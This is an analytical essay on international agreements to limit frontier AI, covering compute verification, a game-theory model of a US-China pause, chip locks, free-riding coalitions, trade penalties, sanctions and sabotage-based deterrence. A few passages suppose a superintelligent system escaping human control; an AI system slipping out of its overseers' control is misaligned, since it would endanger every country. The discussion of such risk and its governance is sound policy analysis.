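The only open analysis behind the 10-megawatt line used a program to search satellite images. The program found every data centre in its sample above that size and none below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a state could also disguise a site, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that suppliers' records and construction news could help inspectors decide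 where to look, but predicts that inspectors would struggle with data centres that are underwater or very well guarded.

A small hidden site matters more if a dangerous system needs less compute, and the amount needed falls as methods improve. Proposed strict caps on training vary a thousandfold, from 10^24 to 10^27 calculations. A state might also use a small secret cluster to discover better methods, then do the large training run in a monitored data centre under an innocent description. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* describes this as a possible way around the rules. Counting chips may therefore not be enough, and inspectors may ask to see code.

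Verification tools are at different stages of development. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged many of the ideal technical methods not yet feasible, but were hopeful because they thought more access, such as physical inspection of data centres, could often replace them. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, relying on access is also a difficulty, because states find access the hardest thing to grant. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, examine checks on where chips are, who uses them and for what, which could be working in about a year. They designed these checks to enforce American export controls, but think the same checks could later help monitor an international agreement.

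China would hardly trust an American device that reported on Chinese data centres. Aarne and Petrie, who propose chips that can prove how their owners use them, acknowledge this problem and cite the suspicion that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest that each bloc could supply its own security processor, and the chip would lock itself if the processors' results did not match. An international body could also test finished chips at random. If it tested one in every thousand, it would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised chips.

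The United States and China have none of this in place. Koopmanschap and Barten describe solutions to even the first two tasks as unfinished, and they do not consider how each government would check that the other was enforcing the rules at home. A verifying body could probably start by counting chips in large declared data centres. Proving what those chips compute without exposing secrets would take longer, and nobody has shown that small hidden sites can be found reliably.

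### An agreement with a clock

Even good inspections may protect an agreement less in its second year than in its first. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, argues this with a mathematical model in a November 2026 preprint, which other researchers have had little time to examine. Gan discloses using Anthropic's Claude to help derive the algebra and write the simulation code, and takes responsibility for checking both.

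The model has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower does its own research, which speeds up as its compute grows and its models improve. It also learns from the leader through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the frontier, which closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month. In Gan's example, diffusion at first provides 81 per cent of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to learn from it and must rely more on its own slower research, so it takes 12 months to close the six-month gap.

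Now suppose both states agree to stop making AI more capable while they continue research on safety. At each review date the model goes through four steps:

1. The leader proposes a level of monitoring. If the follower refuses, both race.
2. If the follower accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and each then either pauses or secretly advances.
3. If only one advances, inspectors may discover it within the response window, the time the other state has before it loses its position.
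4. If they do, the other state decides whether to restart its own programme or go on waiting.

Gan assigns a value of 2.5 to a mutual pause, before the cost of monitoring, and 1.0 to a race. A state that breaks the pause without being caught gets 3.2, and the rival that is still pausing gets 0.6. If the state is caught, a race follows. If c is the chance of being caught, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2c on average, which is no better than the pause once c reaches about 32 per cent.

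This surprisingly low detection rate deters a government that weighs average payoffs, but about two in three breakouts would still succeed if a government tried them anyway. A state might reasonably want better odds, but it will not accept monitoring whose burden exceeds its gain from the agreement, which is 1.5 in this example. Even at the start of the pause, the most monitoring that both states would accept catches only about half of all breakouts.

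The need for deterrence sets a minimum level of monitoring, and the cost of monitoring sets a maximum. A shorter response window raises the minimum, because inspectors have to work faster to have the same chance of catching a cheat. In Gan's example, the minimum equals the maximum when the window is 6.89 months, and with any shorter window no level of monitoring is both strong enough to deter cheating and cheap enough.

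The window shrinks because a pause in research does not stop anyone from building data centres. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. A follower that cheats late in the pause starts from the same capability as one that cheats early, but it has more computing power and catches up sooner. Comparing only the two states' best models would not reveal this change. Catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. The catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9, after which the example can no longer support cooperation.

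Better terms can delay this date. If the states also commit to the same amount of safety research and inspectors verify it, cooperation becomes safer and more valuable, and can last until month 25.5 in the example. Halving the cost of monitoring instead moves the date to month 31.8. Gan's game stops applying then, but cooperation doesn't fail, because a cheat could no longer catch up before the 36-month pause is due to end. Doubling the monitoring cost rules out an agreement from the start. Restart speed also matters, since a leader that needs two months to restart can count on cooperation only until month 10.9.

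These dates depend on values that Gan chose for illustration. The payoffs do not come from evidence about any government, and several other inputs, including the 12 months to catch up, come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Three assumptions matter especially:

- **The follower depends heavily on diffusion.** If diffusion provides 41 per cent of its early progress instead of 81, cooperation lasts only until month 2.5. A follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, and no agreement can begin unless monitoring is cheaper.
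- **Being overtaken is decisive.** In Gan's own simulation, a leader that waited out the whole 36 months while its rival advanced would fall behind but still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If only that finish counts, the follower's breakout would not be decisive.
- **Governments see a race as dangerous, but survivable.** The payoffs assume a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe if both race. In the scenario behind the model the figure is 80 per cent, and the leader would then rather keep waiting than answer a breakout. Its threat becomes believable only after six months of safety research, and cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

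The first assumption is the most troubling for an agreement between Washington and Beijing. American accusations of distillation suggest that Chinese developers learn from American models, but nobody has measured how much of their progress this explains. If China relied mainly on its own research, it would be a more dangerous partner in a pause than its six-month lag implies. The same would be true if it had many more chips.

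The mechanism is more convincing than the dates. The window shrinks in every version of the model Gan tries, except where there was no window to begin with, and doubling the whole period of AI development moves the date by only a few days. But the mechanism depends on growing compute, which Gan assumes. A treaty that also limited data centre construction should make the window shrink more slowly, though it would restrict civilian AI too and so run into the dilemma that Vaynman and Volpe describe.

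Gan's model leaves out some factors that would make cooperation harder and one that would make it easier. Monitoring in the model costs money but never exposes a secret, so Coe and Vaynman's trade-off would make agreement harder than the model suggests. False alarms could also end a pause that both sides were keeping. But the model treats each review separately, and states that expected to renew the agreement many times would have more to lose by cheating, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The AI Futures Project's own plan is for the United States and China to pause from 2035 to 2040. None of the examples above supports cooperation for more than about 32 months, so a five-year pause might need inspections that tightened over time, or AI development might have to restart before 2040.

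### Alarms or locks

Negotiators could try to prevent cheating instead of detecting it. Aarne and Petrie compare two kinds of agreement that use their proposed chips. Under a verification-based agreement, the chips produce proof of what they have computed, and other states retaliate if the proof is missing or shows a violation. Under a ruleset-based agreement, the chips block forbidden work, and the rules can change only if all or most member states sign the update.

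Aarne and Petrie argue that locks, though they look safer than alarms, may give the first state to cheat a bigger advantage. Suppose a state secretly finds a flaw that lets it unlock thousands of its own chips. Its rivals' chips stay locked, and the rivals may need a long time to unlock them after discovering the breach. The cheating state might even refuse to sign an update that would help them. With alarms alone, the rivals' chips were never locked, so the rivals can respond as soon as they learn of the breach. The cheating state then gets a shorter head start and has less reason to cheat.

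Relying on alarms without locks has its own dangers. A state could claim that some of its chips were lost, send them to a secret data center, and use them for forbidden work, which locks would still prevent. An agreement without locks could also collapse very quickly, because every member would have the computing power to start racing immediately. The prospect of a quick collapse might discourage cheating, but the speed would make any collapse more dangerous.

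Aarne and Petrie accept that locks would be more stable in one case, a breakout so fast that it brought victory or disaster before anyone could respond. If states could verify compliance almost immediately, such a breakout would have to succeed within hours, which Aarne and Petrie, writing in 2025, did not find plausible. Their preference for alarms therefore depends on fast verification. In Gan's example, the least monitoring that deters a breakout at the start of the pause would take 31 months on average to discover one. With detection that slow, the victim's unlocked chips would be of little use, because the victim would usually learn of the breakout after its rival had caught up.

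## What do states that stay outside do to an agreement?

Inspections and locked chips work only on states that have accepted them. A state that never joined can build frontier AI openly without violating the treaty. It may also benefit from some of the safety that members create. Economists call this free-riding, and it can keep an agreement small even if every member complies.

### Why a treaty may stop at three members

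Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) found that countries could achieve very little by treaty when many of them share a resource and no third party can enforce the agreement. Economists use two conditions to test whether a group of members will last. The group has internal stability if no member would gain by leaving, and external stability if no outsider would gain by joining. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) traces these conditions to a 1983 study of price-fixing cartels.

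Suppose ten identical states can each restrain their AI developers. A state that does so loses 8 but gives all ten states, including itself, a benefit of 3 each. A state acting alone would have a net loss of 5, so none does it. If k states restrain their developers, each of them gets 3k − 8 and each of the others gets 3k. Assume also that the states that join an agreement keep their word and decide together whether to restrain their developers. They will do so only if 3k is more than 8, which requires at least three members.

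| Members | Each member gets | A member that leaves gets | Each outsider gets | An outsider that joins gets | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 4 | 66 |
| 4 | 4 | 9 | 12 | 7 | 88 |
| 9 | 19 | 24 | 27 | 22 | 198 |
| 10 | 22 | 27 | – | – | 220 |

Only a group of three is stable. If one of the three left, the other two would lose 2 each by continuing, so they would stop and the state that left would get nothing. A fourth state would not join, because its payoff would fall from 9 to 4. In any larger group, a member gains by leaving because the rest would still continue. With three members, the total payoff to all states is 66 out of a possible 220, and each outsider gets nine times as much as each member.

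*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) uses a linear model in which the stable number of members is the smallest whole number above the cost divided by the benefit. Here the ratio is 8/3, so the stable number is three. The rule is discouraging because it implies that participation is highest when states have least to gain from cooperating. If restraint cost 28 instead of 8, all ten states would join, because the treaty would be worthless if any of them stayed out, but they would gain only 20 in total.

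The ten states might try to keep everyone in by threatening to abandon restraint for good if anyone left. But the nine that remained would still get 19 each by continuing and nothing by stopping, so they would be tempted to overlook the departure. Barrett showed that such a threat is believable only in a small enough group, and that the payoffs determine how small. In his model, two patient states in a prisoner's dilemma can always sustain full cooperation, but with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 4, three states are already too many.

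Barrett was writing about the environment, where countries rarely fear that a free-rider will come to dominate them. Rival AI powers do fear this, which makes their threat to resume work if another leaves more believable. If China left an agreement, the United States would probably resume its own work rather than lose its lead, and China would know that. But a small state without a frontier laboratory could leave and expect the others to continue cooperating.

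Barrett also argued that a treaty able to stop members from leaving can stop them from cheating without further measures, because the most a cheat can do is behave like an outsider. But he assumed that every state can see what the others do, so his model leaves out secret breakouts.

### When one refusal is enough

Now suppose that the benefit of 30 each arrives only if all ten states hold back. This is a weakest-link problem, in which the result for everyone depends on the least restrained actor. Full membership again gives 22 each, but it is now stable, because a state that left to free-ride would avoid the cost but lose the benefit, and end up with 0. If one state still refuses, the nine that hold back get −8 each.

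It is also stable for all ten states to race, so this is a stag hunt with ten players. Each state should hold back only if it is at least 27 per cent sure that all nine others will. If the others decide independently, it must be about 86 per cent sure of each one. With a hundred states, it must be nearly 99 per cent sure of each.

People find this kind of coordination hard even when their interests are identical. *The Corona-Pandemic* (Caparrós and Finus, 2020) describes experiments in which each participant picks a number from 1 to 7, and payoffs depend on the lowest number in the group. If all pick 7, each earns 130. Picking 1 guarantees 70, while picking 7 when somebody else picks 1 earns 10. The average choice fell below 2 over the rounds. Results improved when participants could form a team, which needed everyone's consent and adopted the lowest number any member had proposed. About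 90 per cent of proposed teams formed, and the lowest number in a group was then typically between 4 and 7.

A treaty can offer similar protection by taking effect only after all ten states have ratified it, so that no state gives up 8 while waiting for the others. But the most reluctant state then decides whether there is a treaty. Caparrós and Finus found that when countries differ in how much they value the result, the one that values it least sets the level for everyone unless the others compensate it.

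The example also assumes that a state gains nothing by refusing. If a government expected more than 22 from building alone, perhaps because it hoped to dominate the rest, full membership would again be unstable.

Agreements are also harder to sustain when nobody knows where the danger begins. According to Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), lecture slides on a later paper by Barrett, an uncertain threshold for catastrophe turns coordination back into the harder problem of cooperation. A state may then hope that a little less restraint on its part will make no difference. In the climate model of *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (2025), the threat of crossing a tipping point strengthens free-riding and shrinks the coalition. AI has the same uncertainty, since nobody knows how large a training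 run it would take to produce a catastrophically dangerous system.

### Which dangers of AI have a weakest link?

AI-assisted fraud and most cyberattacks resemble the first example. Each country that makes its developers secure their models reduces the danger a little for everyone, even if other countries stay lax. Safety research has a similar effect once its results are public. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes an incentive to free-ride on other people's investments in safety. Outsiders make agreements on these matters less effective and less fair, but members still benefit from their own efforts.

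Loss of control over a superintelligence is much closer to a weakest-link problem, because one uncontrolled system could endanger every country. The same is true of openly releasing a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, since a single release would be enough. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, conclude that a halt must extend to all countries. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours such a halt, and believe that AI developers are not on course to solve the control problem in time. Their conclusion follows if they are right about the danger, but a government that expected superintelligence to obey whoever built it would expect one state to gain from it rather than all states to lose.

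Outsiders therefore matter more to some bodies than to others. A convening body can share research and accident reports among whoever attends. A verifying body can make its members' data centres safer even if other countries adopt none of its rules. But a body meant to prevent superintelligence could fail because of one capable state outside it.

### How an outsider can undo the members' restraint

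If members pause, outsiders can catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that the next closest developer would take perhaps a couple of years to catch up if the United States and China paused together. They base these estimates on how far apart countries' models are now. Catching up could take longer, as it does in Gan's model, because a follower learns less from leaders who have stopped.

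An agreement could also help a country outside it become the rival its members fear. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett calls it "leakage" when activity moves to countries outside a treaty as members cut back. A ban on large training runs would make countries without a ban more attractive to developers. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research they want to restrict, so a government outside the agreement might need to recruit only a small fraction of them.

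Researchers who moved to a state outside the agreement would still need a data centre there. Finke (2026) reports in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that developers have built a frontier data centre in as little as four months, and that the fastest plan for one drawing about a gigawatt is twelve months. Members could block chip exports more easily than emigration.

The number of chips an outsider needs depends partly on the limit members set for themselves. Scher and colleagues propose prohibiting training runs above 10^24 calculations. If an H100 chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, a thousand of them would reach that limit in about a month. An outsider could therefore exceed the members' limit with a site no more conspicuous than a hospital. Its model would not yet match the best existing ones, which members could keep using, but the outsider would be free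 to continue training. With a higher limit, an outsider would need a larger and more visible site to exceed it, but members could also get closer to the danger they were trying to avoid.

An outsider that published a model's weights would share its progress with everyone, including people inside member states. It could do this even if it were months behind the frontier, especially if the members had stopped advancing. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so inspectors who watch for large training runs would miss most of the published model's users. Scher and colleagues accept that once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe just by being run, governments would need more invasive means to control the use of models as well as their training.

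An outsider can give members a reason to leave even before it builds anything dangerous. Many treaties allow withdrawal, and some arms control treaties require a departing state to name the extraordinary events that justify leaving. Finke imagines an outsider, long well behind, that acquires enough chips to train at the members' limit and starts building a data centre. Members would want time to restart before it finished, so Finke recommends letting a state leave at four months' notice, which is shorter than most of 86 international agreements require. This assumes that members could neither prevent nor foresee the outsider's purchases.

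A short notice period also gives members little warning when one of them leaves for other reasons. A new government may not want the agreement its predecessor joined. Grabisch and colleagues note that Canada left the Kyoto Protocol and the United States left the Paris Agreement. A capable member that withdrew from an AI agreement would be more dangerous than a country that had never joined, because it would already have the chips and the staff. An outsider's new data centre might also give a government that already wanted to leave an excuse to do so.

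### How many outsiders could build frontier AI?

Few states could do all of this. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) identifies only the United States and China as places where developers build frontier models. It counts a jurisdiction as having a frontier developer only if a company headquartered there had trained a model at or above a threshold based on Californian law by 30 July 2026. The count relies on published estimates of training compute, so it would miss a secret project.

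The number of states that could join the United States and China at the frontier is harder to estimate. According to the United Nations panel, all other countries together produced 13 notable models in 2025. At most 13 other countries therefore led work on one, and probably fewer, because some will have produced more than one. Many of these models were some way behind the frontier. A reasonable estimate is that two states can build frontier AI now and that a handful, or a dozen at most, could attempt it within a few years if they obtained enough chips. A rich government with no record in AI might unexpectedly join them by hiring foreign researchers.

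Most of the world's other states, well over 150 of them, could stay outside without threatening a limit on frontier training. Some could still matter if companies relocated there or smugglers sent chips there. But a state whose companies make essential chip machinery, processors or memory could undermine the agreement by staying outside and letting those companies sell to anyone, even if it trained no models itself.

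The small number of capable states is encouraging, since two states can sustain an agreement that ten could not. But the states most willing to join may have the least to restrain. Grabisch and colleagues report that when researchers allowed countries to differ in their costs and benefits, large stable coalitions formed only if they included countries that contributed little to the common good. The appeal by 22 leaders for a UN institution has this weakness, because neither the United States nor China signed it. If only states without frontier developers joined, the race would continue even if they all kept their promises.

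Barrett points out that even if every country signs a treaty, they can still free-ride together by agreeing on obligations so light that none wants to leave. An AI agreement would be such a treaty if the United States and China joined on condition that it never limited their largest training runs.

### How long will scarce chips keep that number small?

States outside an agreement might seem unimportant for now because a few companies make the necessary chips and most of the known chips are in the United States and China. Scher and colleagues expect that if both countries were seriously worried, a coalition they led could bring in other potential developers or suppress their work. Finke also thinks every state able to host frontier development would probably sign. Loss of control would then be a weakest-link problem among a few governments instead of more than 190.

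This is a good argument about new frontier models, but it is weaker if many existing chips are hidden, and it hardly applies to models whose weights are already public.

The advantage will also shrink as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a capability that takes a cluster of 10,000 H100 chips today would take 1,000 in about two years and 100 in a little over four. By Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates of what is visible from outside, the site needed would shrink from one that satellites can usually find to something like a hospital, and then to a shipping container.

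Progress could also be less regular than this. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed sevenfold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Another advance of that size could make several outsiders capable with little warning. Progress might instead slow under an agreement, because the laboratories it would restrain do much of the research that saves computing power. Scher and colleagues want to restrict that research to slow progress, but the restriction would bind only members.

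New chipmakers would also weaken the argument. Scher and colleagues warn that AI hardware will spread and that supply chain bottlenecks may loosen the longer governments wait. China is the most important case, because if it stayed outside the agreement and made all its own advanced chips, controls on foreign chips would have little effect on it.

How long members have before a smaller outsider could build a dangerous system depends on how much computing power that would take, which nobody knows. If it took 100,000 chips today instead of 10,000, and the number needed fell threefold each year, members would have about two more years before a site the size of a hospital was enough.

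## What can members do about states that refuse to join?

Members can reward a state for joining or penalise it for staying out, though they cannot order it to join. They can offer it access to their technology, close their markets to it, refuse to sell it chips or, at the extreme, destroy its data centres. The harsher measures usually do more harm to members too, and destroying data centres could start a war.

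### Benefits that members keep for themselves

A club benefit is one that members can share and deny to outsiders. Members of an AI agreement could share advanced models, time on large computers and knowledge about safety. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international body spread safe AI technology and monitor companies for governments that lack the staff to do it. A poorer country could then join cheaply.

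Compute is the easiest of these benefits to withhold, because it sits in data centers whose owners can refuse access. Withholding models is less effective, because an outsider that can download open-weight models has less reason to accept inspections in exchange for slightly better ones. Safety knowledge is a poor benefit to reserve for members, because they would suffer too if a laboratory outside the agreement lost control of a system for lack of a known safeguard. Members would probably do better to publish most of what they learn about safety and ration compute instead.

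Sharing also creates a risk for members, since a government that receives a frontier model can misuse it or leave the authority and keep it. And the offer is least attractive to the states whose membership matters most. The United States and China build their own models, and a government that hopes to overtake them wants more than supervised access to the models they already have.

### Access to members' markets

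Trager and colleagues would add a trade penalty. Their proposed International AI Organization would certify countries, rather than companies, if their regulations meet common minimum standards. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export chips to those countries. National regulators would deal with the companies, so foreign inspectors would see fewer trade secrets. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that a few major players could start the scheme and that their trade bans would give other states a reason to follow. The plan does not cover AI that governments build for their armed forces and intelligence agencies.

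Civil aviation already works partly this way, since governments decide what to do about countries that don't meet the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rates each country's regulator rather than its airlines. According to the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, a country can fail because it lacks the necessary laws or its regulator lacks the expertise to apply them. Mexico failed in May 2021. According to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment* (2021), Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones. American airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican flights under their own names. Mexico regained the higher rating in September 2023.

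The FAA (2022) also downgraded Russia's rating in April 2022. The United States had already closed its airspace to Russian aircraft over the invasion of Ukraine, so the downgrade took away almost no access. Threatening to restrict market access can influence a country only while it still has access to lose.

Mexico already belonged to ICAO, so its case is evidence about keeping members to a standard rather than attracting outsiders. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which has about forty members and sets rules against money laundering, is a closer test because it also puts pressure on countries that never joined. In 2000 and 2001 it named 23 countries and territories as uncooperative, which made banks elsewhere wary of dealing with them. By late 2006 all of them had changed enough to leave the list. Countries on its present "grey list" have promised to correct their weaknesses by agreed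 dates, according to FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026). However, passing a law is easier than enforcing it, and North Korea has been on a harsher list for more than a decade without giving way.

An import ban would be harder to apply to AI than to aircraft. A customs officer can identify a Mexican airliner but cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car part. As AI spreads through the economy, a strict ban would cover most trade and raise prices for members' consumers, while a loose one would be easy to evade. The threat of a ban may also weaken over time. Finke is unsure whether states with advanced AI will keep gaining from trade with states that lack it. An outsider that expected to build such AI might care little about losing its export markets for a few years.

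### How large must a penalty be?

The economist William Nordhaus studied trade penalties of this kind in *Climate Clubs* (2015). In his model of climate policy, coalitions without penalties were stable only if they cut emissions very little. A small uniform tariff on all imports from non-members was enough to create a large coalition that made deep cuts. The tariff worked less well when the club set a more expensive target.

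The ten-state example in the previous section shows how a modest penalty can have such a large effect. Joining would reduce a fourth state's payoff from 9 to 4, so it will join only if the penalty for staying out exceeds 5. The threshold is the same for every later state, because restraint reduces each one's payoff by the same net amount. Raising the penalty from 4 to 6 would therefore bring in all the remaining states, none of which would join at 4.

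In practice a small club may be unable to impose a penalty of 6. Suppose an outsider loses 1 for each member that refuses to trade with it. Three members can then impose a penalty of only 3, and the fourth state stays out. If the club reached six members, the penalty would be 6, the seventh state would join, and the rest would follow. The founders could reach six by paying early joiners or by writing the treaty to take effect only after six states had ratified it. A club that included both the United States and China could probably impose a large enough penalty from the start, because few countries could do without access to both.

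The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the best real example of members restricting trade with non-members. Members had to stop importing these chemicals from non-members from 1990, and stop exporting to them from 1993. A further rule covered products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Every member of the United Nations has since ratified the protocol.

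Whether the trade rules caused this is less certain. Barrett thinks they were central, because they made joining the better choice for each country once enough others had joined. Duncan Brack, who studied the rules in the 1990s, gives the example of South Korea, which at first expanded production but joined when it saw the cost of losing Western markets. But China and India joined only after members agreed in 1990 to set up a fund for developing countries' extra costs. The fund was a club benefit, since only members could draw on it. Companies were also developing substitutes that made the chemicals easier to give up. The trade threat, the fund and the substitutes all arrived within a few years, so nobody can say how many countries the threat alone would have persuaded.

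AI has no such substitutes, because a government that gives up a more capable system cannot buy a harmless one that does the same work. An AI agreement could still copy the protocol's provision that lets members trade with a non-member that follows the rules. This matters for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but cannot join most treaties as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by an AI agreement and accept inspections, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

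### Refusing to sell chips

The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 makes access to AI chips a main reward for joining. Members could normally buy chips from one another, with a technical body tracking each sale, but would normally refuse to sell them to non-members. The draft is stricter about chipmaking machinery, which even members could buy only with the consent of an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China. Without this restriction, a country might join, build a chip industry with other members' help and then leave. If these limits proved too weak, members could also stop outsiders from renting chips over the internet or using members' AI models.

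Export controls have a practical advantage over import bans because only a few countries have to apply them. But those countries lose all the sales, so other members might have to compensate them.

The nearest test of penalizing a state that refuses to join is the American policy of restricting chip sales to China, which began in October 2022. The test is imperfect because Washington wanted to hold China back, not to bring it into an agreement. The controls have made advanced chips scarcer in China, but China's best models are only about half a year behind America's, and Scher and colleagues note that some notable AI chips now come from a Chinese supply chain. Washington has also tightened and loosened the controls several times. If a penalty changes with the state of trade talks, a government has little reason to think signing a treaty would end it.

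Controls would be much more effective against a smaller outsider with no chip industry. It could buy smuggled chips or wait for better methods that need fewer chips, but it could not quickly replace its lost suppliers.

### Sanctions and force

Economic sanctions are meant to hurt a country well beyond its AI industry, for instance by freezing its assets or cutting off its trade. Gary Hufbauer and colleagues, in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), judged about a third of 204 attempts at least partly successful, and about half of those that sought only a modest change. Robert Pape had earlier re-examined forty successes claimed in a previous edition and accepted only five. Such counts may understate how well threats work, because a government that expects sanctions to hurt may give in before anyone imposes them. Still, getting a great power to give up a technology that it thinks will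 decide the balance of power would be much harder than getting a small state to open a few data centres to inspectors.

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, members would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, though a member could skip these steps in an emergency. If there were credible evidence that any state, inside or outside the agreement, was trying to build superintelligence, a member could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The action would have to be necessary, proportionate and limited to the AI project. The attacker would have to explain its actions publicly and stop once the danger had passed, and other members would promise not to retaliate.

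A state that wanted to leave the agreement would have to give twelve months' notice and use that time to hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its chip-making machinery. Even after it left, other members could attack it if they found evidence that it was building superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues argue that open threats deter better than implied ones and that written conditions make abuse less likely. A non-member would have reason to doubt the second claim. The draft presumes that anyone who trains a model above its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. That presumption could apply to a state that had never accepted the limit of 10^24 calculations and was training a model weaker than those members already used. The executive council would review each attack afterwards, but it acts only by consensus, so the United States or China could presumably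 block a finding against itself.

Past attacks on nuclear programmes suggest that force often delays them. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The later strikes suggest that the sabotage had not ended the programme. An attack can even strengthen a government's resolve. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 led Iraq to begin a secret and more determined effort to build a nuclear weapon.

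Bombing a data centre would destroy scarce chips that a small outsider might be unable to replace, but the outsider would keep any copies of the model stored elsewhere and what its researchers had learned. If the outsider had nuclear weapons, or an ally that did, members would also have to consider whether a limited strike might escalate.

### Deterrence without an authority

States that are prepared to sabotage one another's projects might be able to restrain AI without creating an authority. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) sets out a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Like Katzke and Futerman, it expects rivals to attack a project that might give its owner a "strategic monopoly", meaning decisive power, such as the ability to locate every enemy submarine or stop every enemy missile. The rivals would begin with covert sabotage and, if necessary, move on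 to open cyberattacks or bombing. Each government would therefore expect its own attempt to fail and would not try.

MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack after it happens. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that the United States seriously considered preventive action in the early 1960s, to cripple China's nuclear programme. MAIM also seems to solve the problem of states that refuse to join, because it requires no signatures and refusing gives a state no protection.

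*Against racing to AGI* raises two objections to sabotage. It could lead to military escalation, and states could protect their projects so well that cyberattacks and other sabotage no longer worked. Rivals would then have only the threat of missile strikes left, and would have to choose between bombing a data centre and accepting defeat.

Deterrence also depends on both sides knowing when an attack will follow. A missile launch is unmistakable, but progress towards superintelligence may be gradual and look much like commercial research. Governments could attack a harmless project or notice a dangerous one too late. A state might also seek an advantage short of a strategic monopoly in steps too small to provoke a response. For example, it might develop a cyberweapon that could cripple a rival's power grid.

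Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), states deter rival AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. A state that relied on MAIM would need much of the information that treaty inspectors collect, but would have to get it from spies. An authority that could show a project to be harmless would remove one reason to attack it. MAIM also works best between states that can threaten each other. The United States could probably disable a small country's only large data centre, while that country could do little to stop an American project. Fear of sabotage may give the great powers a good reason to negotiate, but relying on it instead of an agreement would be risky.

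### What the law allows

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty creates no obligations for a state outside it unless that state accepts them in writing. An outsider that trained a model above the members' limit would not be breaking their treaty. Members could still refuse to sell it chips, since they can restrict their own exports without its consent. If the outsider belonged to the World Trade Organization, however, members would have to justify the discrimination, probably under the exceptions for national security or the protection of life.

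Using force needs a stronger justification. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Scher and colleagues argue that the scale and speed of the danger would justify acting earlier. Many lawyers accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen, but a training run is not an attack, and perhaps nobody can tell whether it will lead to one. Israel said it had bombed the Iraqi reactor in self-defence, but the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid.

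The UN Security Council can bind states that never signed the treaty. In 2004 it required every state to adopt laws to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other private groups. It could in principle impose a limit on AI training in the same way. But the United States and China could each veto limits on themselves and their friends, so the Council could most easily impose limits on states that do not build frontier AI.

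Members could also have a legal reason to leave if an outsider caught up. Finke points out that the Vienna Convention sometimes allows a state to withdraw from a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, and thinks a non-member with a realistic chance of overtaking the members could qualify. But the parties must not have foreseen the change, which would be difficult to argue if the treaty had detailed rules about outsiders.

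### Who pays for the punishment?

Members can free-ride on each other's punishment of outsiders, just as outsiders free-ride on members' restraint. In the ten-state example, suppose each member loses 0.2 in trade for every outsider it excludes. Three members facing seven outsiders lose 1.4 each, more than the 1 each gains from the agreement. Nine members facing one outsider lose 0.2 each, and each would gain 3 if the outsider joined. That loss is small compared with the gain, but each of the nine would still prefer to keep trading and let the other eight apply the pressure.

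Companies have the same temptation. Scher and colleagues cite the precedent of CoCom, the committee through which Western states restricted exports to the communist bloc during the Cold War. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway evaded those restrictions and sold the Soviet Union equipment that could make submarine propellers quieter.

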